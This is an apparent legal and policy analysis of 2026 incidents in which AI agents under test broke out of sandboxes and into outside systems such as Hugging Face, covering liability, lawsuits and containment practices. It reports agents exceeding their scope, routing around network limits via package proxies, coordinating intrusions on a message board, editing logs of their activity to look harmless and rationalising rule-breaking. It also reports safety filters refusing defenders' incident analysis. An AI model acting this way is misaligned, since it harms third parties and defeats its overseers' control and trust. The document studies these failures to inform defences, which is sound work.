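Some lawyers think prosecutors could succeed without proving intent to cause harm. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage and argue that a laboratory may be reckless if it tells a powerful model to exploit software flaws, switches off its safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against reckless testing.

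But the offence that Cohen and colleagues cite applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the access itself is not enough.

Their precedents also involve intentional access. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled university, government and military computers. He had not wanted the damage, but he had designed the program to enter machines without permission, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In a 2021 civil case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote update that it had intentionally sent to a car and that allegedly damaged the car's system. A laboratory that believed its agent was confined to a practice network, by contrast, did not intend to access any outside computer.

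A prosecutor would have a better case if the operator had connected the agent to the internet and told it to find the answer by any means. The operator would then have accepted break-ins as a method, even without knowing whose computer the agent would enter.

British law leaves a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) raises the question of whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should be an offence, since section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent. Section 3 covers people who recklessly impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. But they must also know that their actions are unauthorised, so it would probably not apply to an operator unaware of the intrusion.

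Repeated incidents make a company's claim of ignorance less convincing, but they are much better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of knowingly committing the basic hacking offence. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, went further, telling Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that a repetition would be "at a minimum knowing". However, a company can expect an incident without knowingly causing it, just as a haulage firm knows that one of its lorries will probably crash some day but does not knowingly cause the crash.

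In an AFP report carried by eNCA, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described recklessness as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This is stricter than the usual American definition, which is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An operator that restarted a test after agents had escaped from it might well meet the usual definition but not Calo's.

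Prosecutors can also prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness. Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A laboratory that turned off its monitoring to avoid learning of break-ins would be a good candidate for a finding of wilful blindness, but a laboratory whose staff misread an alarm would not.

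### Suing for the damage

Civil claims are easier because the standard of proof is lower and many do not require intent. The pharmacy chain could sue in England, where it suffered the damage, or in California, where the company is. A Californian judgment would be easier to collect, but Californian courts also generally enforce foreign compensation awards, though not fines, if the foreign court had jurisdiction and the proceedings were fair.

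The CFAA allows a victim to sue, typically after losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Cohen and colleagues see this as a route for claims based on recklessness or foreseeability. But the victim must still prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access, which is the same problem a prosecutor faces. The Act also bars claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and a developer would surely cite this.

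**Negligence** is the more natural claim. The chain would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. A laboratory's own alerts and the earlier incidents could be strong evidence that it should have foreseen the loss. The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because English and Californian courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm. A victim whose files were copied may therefore struggle to recover even a large bill for investigators, although deleted records might count as damaged property.

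**Strict liability** would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. Gabriel Weil has argued since 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting with explosives. One of his reasons is that a victim claiming negligence must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and for some AI risks nobody yet knows an adequate one. He would also allow extra damages after a minor accident that could have been a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risks they run and not only for the harm that occurs.

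Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, compared the laboratories to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Under the common law, a tiger's keeper is usually liable for the harm it causes, whether or not the keeper was negligent. The comparison therefore supports Weil, but only for AI agents that are dangerous in the way tigers are. Most are not, so, as with licensing, a rule limited to tests of hacking ability would be easier to justify.

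Weil's proposal also depends on developers being able to pay, so he would require insurance. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Insurers could still cover a break-in like the one in Manchester.

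**Product liability in the EU** is already a form of strict liability. A 2024 directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply.

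Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, property damage or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Someone whose family photographs were deleted by an agent could sue even if they had never used the agent, but a company such as Hugging Face could not. The directive would not normally cover an internal research model that its developer never put on the market or into service. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based AI claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

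**California's AB 316**, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence in a civil case that it "autonomously caused the harm". A defendant can still argue that the AI was not the cause, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, including that someone knew about the break-in if the claim depends on a knowing one.

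### Developer, contractor, operator or user?

A single incident can involve several careless parties. In England, and for financial losses in California, a victim can generally recover the full amount from any one of those responsible, who can then seek contributions from the others. How blame is divided between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, therefore matters more to the two companies than to a victim. A contract between them may settle who ultimately pays, but it cannot take away an outsider's claim.

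| Party | When a criminal case is plausible | Basis for a civil claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It built or adapted the model to help people break in | Unsafe design, or failure to warn of known behaviour | The operator removed the safeguards or misused the model |
| Testing contractor | It knowingly directed agents at real systems | It left a supposedly closed network open | It followed the developer's instructions |
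| Operator | It learned of the intrusion and let the agent continue | Poor containment, monitoring or response | Nobody could have foreseen this behaviour |
| User | They asked for the break-in, or approved it when they saw the plan | They carelessly gave the agent too much access | They asked for something lawful |

The operator is usually the best defendant, because it decides what the agent can access and is able to stop the agent. In a laboratory's own tests, the operator is often also the developer, so it cannot shift the blame to a separate developer.

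An ordinary user's criminal liability can depend on what they intended and approved. Axios reported that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If he expected it to join a waiting list, he did not intend a crime. If the agent told him it could remove someone and he replied "go ahead", he would be at serious risk of prosecution. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity would add to his risk, because the court treated the user as the person accessing a website when the agent runs on the user's own computer.

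Government operators are the hardest to sue, because foreign courts generally grant them immunity. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected a Maryland man's computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrongdoing took place abroad. Someone harmed by the UK AI Security Institute's test would do better to sue in Britain, or to ask their own government to take up the matter.

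### What authorities and victims have done so far

American officials have shown little interest in prosecuting the laboratories. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI for illegal access, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors must prove. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents.

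Hugging Face has chosen not to sue "at this time". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants lawmakers to hold companies accountable for such attacks. Hugging Face could still sue, because victims generally have two years to bring a CFAA claim.

On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It asked for an injunction against further unauthorised access but no damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

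LASST relies on California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges both the agents and OpenAI's staff had the necessary knowledge. The complaint cites agents' written reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". A court would have to decide whether a model's text can prove a company's knowledge when no employee had read it.

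LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as an injury in a medical association's case against an insurer, which supports this argument. AB 316 may help LASST less, because it concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than LASST.

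California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not need to prove an injury to his office. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November for unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The case is the most promising so far because it can succeed without proof that anyone meant the agents to attack.

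OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, as Californian courts have sometimes done. Bonta's request for binding orders on how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the penalties. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

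Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege, among other things, that agents entered an Australian government health database and sent Philadelphia's police a false report. In September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

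The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also been investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded information from both companies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The FTC can act against unfair practices without proving intent, and its powers cover conduct in the United States that injures people abroad. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

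Congress is also considering a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for agents' hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Mills, a developer could be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it had reason to know what its system could do. An operator could be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage, which raises the question of how software can be reckless.

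If the bill passed, American prosecutors could charge a laboratory's managers without proving that the managers intended a break-in. Prosecutors might still struggle to extradite a manager from Britain, where the same carelessness would not necessarily be a crime.

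## How should developers constrain agents that can reach foreign systems?

A court or foreign government investigating an intrusion will ask whether the agent had permission, what the operator knew, what it did to prevent the intrusion, and how it responded. Developers and operators can prepare for those questions before an agent starts work. The tests that went wrong in 2026 provide good evidence of which precautions work, because the organisations involved later re-ran parts of them under different conditions.

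### A written list of permitted targets

Hacking offences depend on authorisation, so an agent that may do more than read public pages needs a written list of the systems whose owners have agreed to let it do so. The list should state what the agent may do on each system and when that permission ends.

None of the prompts in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated contained such a list. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not told its agents to stay away from outsiders either. AISI said that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, needed that instruction.

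The list of permitted targets has to be precise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's, so a list of company names might not have stopped it. A list of network addresses would have excluded the real company, but addresses can go out of date. The target of Anthropic's research model, for example, shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned the neighbouring addresses, decided that the systems there belonged to other contestants in the exercise, and broke into one. An agent should therefore treat a missing target as a reason to stop.

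Anthropic now asks testers to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If such a claim turns out to be false, the model may start to doubt that anything it sees is real.

Only the operator should be able to add to the list. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent paused because it thought the task did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on their improvised message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

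### How much do instructions help?

Anthropic tested this by "resampling" its incidents. Researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, edited what the model would see, and let it continue from there many times. Another model then judged whether it had gone on with the attack. For Opus 4.7, they started from the real company's system:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted on the real system | Replays in which it did more than read |
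|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note to the model saying that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made little, because the model had already identified it as real. Yet the model raised permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. This suggests that an operator should require an agent to name the source of its permission, not just ask whether it has any.

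Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 55% after one more turn and 40% after three. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end. It would be safer for the software around the model to repeat the rule, or check that the target is one of the named systems, before each risky step.

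These replays started from records in which the model had often already misbehaved, and the researchers simulated some of the responses from outside systems. Both could make the model's behaviour unrepresentative. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates, because a grading model that is too strict or too lenient distorts the differences less.

Anthropic also tested whether models would repeat the behaviour from a fresh start, using a new simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a test of 150 runs, 82% of Mythos 5's runs were severely harmful,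 compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

The true rates in a fixed environment are probably lower, because the auditor was pushing the models to misbehave. Anthropic also does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model believed, correctly in this case, that the situation was at least partly fake. Even so, the models often ignored their stated scope, so a written list is not enough. After these results, Anthropic could also hardly tell a court that it had no reason to foresee such behaviour.

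OpenAI found that using the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The figure covers both measures together, so it does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

### Network limits that enforce the list

An operator accused of negligence has to show that it took reasonable precautions, and a host State may have to show the same if it has a duty of due diligence. A network that blocks connections to addresses outside an approved list is better evidence of care than an instruction in a prompt, because the block still works when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

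Anthropic's new practices for cyber tests start with no internet access. The test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls over what agents can reach. OpenAI is separating risky work from the internet and from its other networks, so that a single break-in does not give access to all of them.

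Developers also need to check the systems they permit agents to reach. In the Hugging Face incident, an internal store of software packages had internet access, and the agents got online by making it send requests for them. The agents that probed government websites in 2026 used a web archive and a link-checking service in a similar way. If the list of permitted systems includes any site that fetches other pages on request, it may in effect include the whole web.

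An agent that shops or does research cannot work from a short list of approved addresses, because the user wants it to find new sites. Its operator can instead limit what it does on the sites it reaches. Network controls could let the agent fetch public pages anywhere but block port scans and any password that the user did not supply. These controls would still miss some attacks, because a malicious database command can appear in the same part of a web address as an ordinary search.

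*Law at the Speed of AI* correctly objects that controls written by the deploying organisation may determine what an agent can reach, but not the authority under which it acts. Opus 4.7 confused the two when it inferred that a company was a permitted target partly because it could connect to the company. Developers should base network limits on the owner's permission and not treat them as a substitute for it.

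All three organisations have also introduced monitoring that can stop a run while it is in progress.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Many claims and most criminal charges depend on what people knew. An agent that asks its operator, "This server seems to belong to another company. Should I continue?" gives the operator that knowledge while there is still time to prevent harm. If the operator says yes without checking, a prosecutor has a much better case against them.

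This gives a cynical operator a reason to build an agent that never asks. Courts can respond by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, or by finding that a careful operator would have required the agent to ask.

An agent should stop when it cannot tell who owns a system, when its target has disappeared, or when it finds a password that nobody gave it. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, goes further in an article by Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, arguing that each new capability an agent acquires during a task should prompt a reassessment of whether to continue.

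The agent also needs a way to give up. Anthropic's research model could not give up without failing, so researchers replayed its run with a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had broken. After discovering that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but its command for doing so did not work.

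Impossible tasks increase the risk that agents will reach into foreign systems. Before the Hugging Face incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic and AISI now want testers to check that a task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

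Developers have a commercial reason to discourage agents from asking questions, because users find the questions annoying. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the second version's training and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it after safety tests showed only a small regression. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

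A sensible compromise is to let agents read public pages without asking, but require them to get permission from someone with the authority to give it before they do anything more intrusive. A user's approval of the plan does not authorize the agent to access someone else's server.

### Signed requests

An affected State that finds an agent in a hospital network will want to know whom to contact. At present, it may have only a network address rented from a cloud company or a label that anyone could have forged, such as the "oai" tag on requests to the US Department of Education.

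Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, would let agents sign their web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

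A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. If the address belonged to OpenAI, the signature would be far stronger evidence than a tag. It would also protect a company from others who pretend to be its agent.

But the draft says that a signature does not show "who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. Signing is voluntary, and an agent can switch to another address. The system also covers only web requests, so a port scan or a direct connection to a database would carry no signature. Meunier and Major designed it for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. If an honest laboratory's agent goes astray, signatures could save days of investigation, provided that the agent does not control the signing.

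A companion draft from the internet standards body IETF, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent's provider publish its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. If the card included the operator's legal name and an emergency contact, an affected State could use it to start a claim or ask for the run to stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a stricter system in which an independent registry ties every agent to an identified legal person. Even a perfect registry would not show whether a government had secretly directed that person, so it could not settle whether the agent's conduct is attributable to a State.

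### Logs and notice

When someone disputes what happened, the operator needs a record of who ran the agent, what instruction it received, which permissions applied, and every system it contacted. The record should include exact times and the name of anyone who approved a risky step. If a government agency ran the agent, whether an intrusion was deliberate coercion or an accident may depend on the instruction.

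An agent must not be able to alter the logs of its own actions. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, and an agent in AISI's test edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. Operators should therefore copy the logs to a separate system as the agent works.

Commands and network traffic are also better evidence than the agent's own explanation. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during replays whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The rate rose to 27% when researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read.

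Detailed logs may help both the victim sue and the operator defend itself. They may also contain users' private messages, so operators should limit who can read the logs and how long they keep them.

An operator that finds an intrusion has a duty to limit the damage. The victim needs to know which systems the agent reached, when, and which passwords to change. It can use this information before anyone knows why the agent misbehaved. AISI told GitHub about its agents' activity before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify users.

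OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar deadline for first notifying the victim would be sensible, even if the message were little more than "our agent may have entered this server".

If the victim is abroad, the operator should also tell its own government. Officials can then contact the affected State before it mistakes an accident for an attack, and take any steps that due diligence may require. Companies worried that the notice will later serve as an admission can limit it to facts, and a delay that allows more damage would be harder to defend than the notice.

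### Who is covered by the new rules?

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the July disclosures, and briefly paused its own. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to the new practices. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

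These changes are voluntary and mainly cover research and testing. Anthropic's practices for outside testers do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour seen in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The problem may not be confined to cyber tests. The agents that tried to inject commands into the Department of Education's database were apparently looking up school statistics. Anthropic ran simulations of ordinary software and data work that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its closed environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Precautions should therefore depend on what an agent can reach and do, even if its task sounds harmless. Anthropic says it plans to extend its guidance beyond evaluations.

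### Whose law should an agent follow?

A list of permitted targets prevents most intrusions, but developers also have to decide which country's rules apply to borderline acts, such as scanning a server or sending it unusual input.

The simplest choice is the law of the **host State**, from which the operator runs the agent. The operator already has to obey that law and probably has lawyers who know it. But an affected State can still apply its own criminal law to effects on its territory, even if the act was legal elsewhere. Operators could also move to whichever country had the weakest law.

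Following the law of the country where the server is located would better match the operator's legal risk, but it is hard to find out which country that is. Many sites use networks that copy their pages to servers around the world, and the address an agent sees may belong to one of those networks. A cloud company can also move a customer's data between countries. An agent that had to know the server's location before opening a page could do very little.

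This standard could also make agents enforce repressive laws. Suppose a reporter in Norway asks an agent to collect public court notices from a server in a country where gathering information about officials is a crime. Few people outside that country would want the agent to refuse.

A third option is to adopt the African Union's rule against any unauthorised access, the strictest position that States have taken on sovereignty. The rule does not bind companies, but a developer could build agents that never enter a system without permission from someone entitled to give it. Such an agent would not need to locate the server or predict the damage. The rule would restrict most private users very little, because breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, but it would greatly restrict intelligence services, which would probably demand a version without it.

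The principle of following the strictest government's rule should cover only access. If it covered every subject, agents would have to obey every country's censors at once. Even with this limit, the principle leaves a gap, because it is unclear whether a scan counts as access.

The most workable standard requires an agent to get permission before entering any system, wherever it is, and to follow the host State's law. Before scanning or probing a system without permission, the agent should determine where the system is and what the law there allows. If it cannot, it should ask the owner.

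### Checking a supplier's server

Suppose a food importer in Texas asks an agent to check a German supplier's ordering site for security flaws before linking it to the importer's accounts. The site runs on a rented server in Finland, and nobody has asked the supplier for permission. The agent considers four steps.

| Step | Law of the host State (United States) | Law where the server is (Finland) | No entry without permission |
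|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public pages | Lawful | Lawful | Allowed |
| Scan for open services | Probably no federal offence | Possibly an attempted break-in | Unclear |
| Send "../" to look for private folders | Possibly an attempted offence | Possibly an attempted break-in | Forbidden |
| Log in with a password found online | Very probably an offence | Very probably an offence | Forbidden |

The importer's good intentions might help in either country, but they would not stop the supplier from suing. The importer also would not want to rely on a Finnish court's view of its motives. German authorities might get involved too, since the supplier is in Germany.

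The agent should begin with the site's public pages. Reading them requires no intrusion and may show that the site uses outdated software, which is useful for the importer to know. The agent should then look for published terms under which the supplier allows testing. If it finds none, it should stop and draft a request for the importer to send.

The supplier's reply should give the server's name, the permitted methods, the dates, and a phone number to call if something breaks. Because the supplier rents the server, it may also need the hosting company's agreement. The supplier's permission covers only its own site, not those of other customers on the same machine. If the agent finds a password to another customer's database during the test, it should report the password without trying it.

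With proper permission, the test is very probably lawful under all three standards. The importer may have to wait a few days, but it gets a better test because the supplier can tell the agent where to look.

### Training agents to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to serve their users loyally but refuse illegal acts, even those that would benefit the user. They warn that lawless agents could endanger life, liberty and the rule of law.

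Part of the argument comes from the law on people who act for others. An employee told to burgle a competitor is still bound by the criminal law and may refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues as saying that this independent duty stops employers from profiting unfairly from harm done on their behalf. An employer with an obedient machine would not face that obstacle. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whether or not it treats them as persons.

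The case for making agents obey the law is especially strong when governments use them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before anyone entrusts them with government power. But an agent working across borders can break one country's law by obeying another's. The American memorandum of August 2026, for example, provides for companies to enter foreign criminals' computers with federal approval. An agent trained to follow American law might carry out such an operation even though it could be a crime where the computers are.

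Developers could require agents to follow a defined set of laws rather than every law in the world. In a discussion of the forum post *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, its author replied that the proposal concerns "some defined set" of rules, and that following all laws seems "both hard and unnecessary". For agents that reach foreign systems, the set could cover offences that most countries share, such as unauthorised access, damage to data and fraud. It could leave out laws on speech and political activity, which would avoid most of the problem of repressive laws. However, at present a handful of mostly American companies would choose the set.

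Even sensible laws can conflict. Belgium protects security researchers who promptly report a flaw to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. China's 2021 rules on software flaws forbid people there to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If an agent working for a researcher in Shanghai found a flaw on a Belgian server, it could not easily satisfy both laws. It should stop and leave the decision to a person with legal advice.

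A model that can state a rule can also argue its way around it. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. In another test, a model reasoned that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". Legal language leaves a lot of room for such arguments, so a short rule such as "do not log in without a password from the user" may work better than a general duty to obey hacking law.

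Training can reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had more practice in respecting limits, and scored their reasoning from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased). The released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This improvement is real, but it does not justify removing the network limits.

The research is at an early stage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls for lawyers and computer scientists to work on it together. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim they reached a consensus.

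### The cost to security research

Agents that refuse anything resembling an attack would also refuse to help defenders. Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked every query because they misclassified the evidence as a request to hack something. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers.

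Determined attackers can use open-weight models and remove any limits the developer added. Strict rules on commercial agents might therefore burden honest researchers more than criminals.

This is a good argument against banning particular techniques, but a weaker one against requiring permission. The same command can be an attack on a stranger's server and a routine test on one's own. A developer could let an agent examine files that the user holds, and scan or probe systems whose owners have agreed. It could verify that agreement by asking the owner to place a code on the server, much as companies already prove that they control a web address.

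The rule would deny some help to researchers who look for flaws in strangers' systems without permission, even in countries that protect such work. Developers could make an exception for known researchers in those countries, with a human approving each target. That would still exclude amateurs, who sometimes find serious flaws.

### Agents that follow treaties

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) apply the same idea to agreements between States. Their agents would carry out a government's instructions but refuse any act that breached a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would assess whether its plan was lawful under the treaty. The State that deployed it would be responsible for the agent's acts under an updated reading of the Articles on State Responsibility.

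Built-in limits on agents could let two rival governments make promises to each other without inspecting everything the other's agents did. For instance, they could agree that neither government's agents would enter designated national networks or attack critical infrastructure. Each would configure its agents to refuse such actions, even if an official later ordered them.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that a model can reflect on a legal issue and decide to refuse. The 2026 incidents support this doubt. Anthropic's research model spent a long time considering whether the internet it had reached was real. When researchers replayed that stretch, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. A model that judges its own compliance with a treaty could make a similar mistake, so it would be safer for a separate system to check compliance.

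Such an agent also has very little to follow at present. Sovereignty and non-intervention are customary rules without an agreed text, and governments disagree about what they forbid. The Budapest Convention requires States to make hacking a crime but does not itself set limits for a government's agents. States would need to negotiate a new treaty, with definitions clear enough for software to apply and a way to recognise the protected systems. A public list of every hospital and power station server would help attackers, so the agents might need to check addresses against a confidential register.

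Maas and Olasunkanmi leave private agents aside for now, although companies ran most of the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. A treaty could require States to impose the same limits on companies, but each State would then have to pass laws and inspect laboratories. Compliance would also be difficult to verify for AI agents run by governments, because a State could show inspectors a compliant model and use a different one for espionage.
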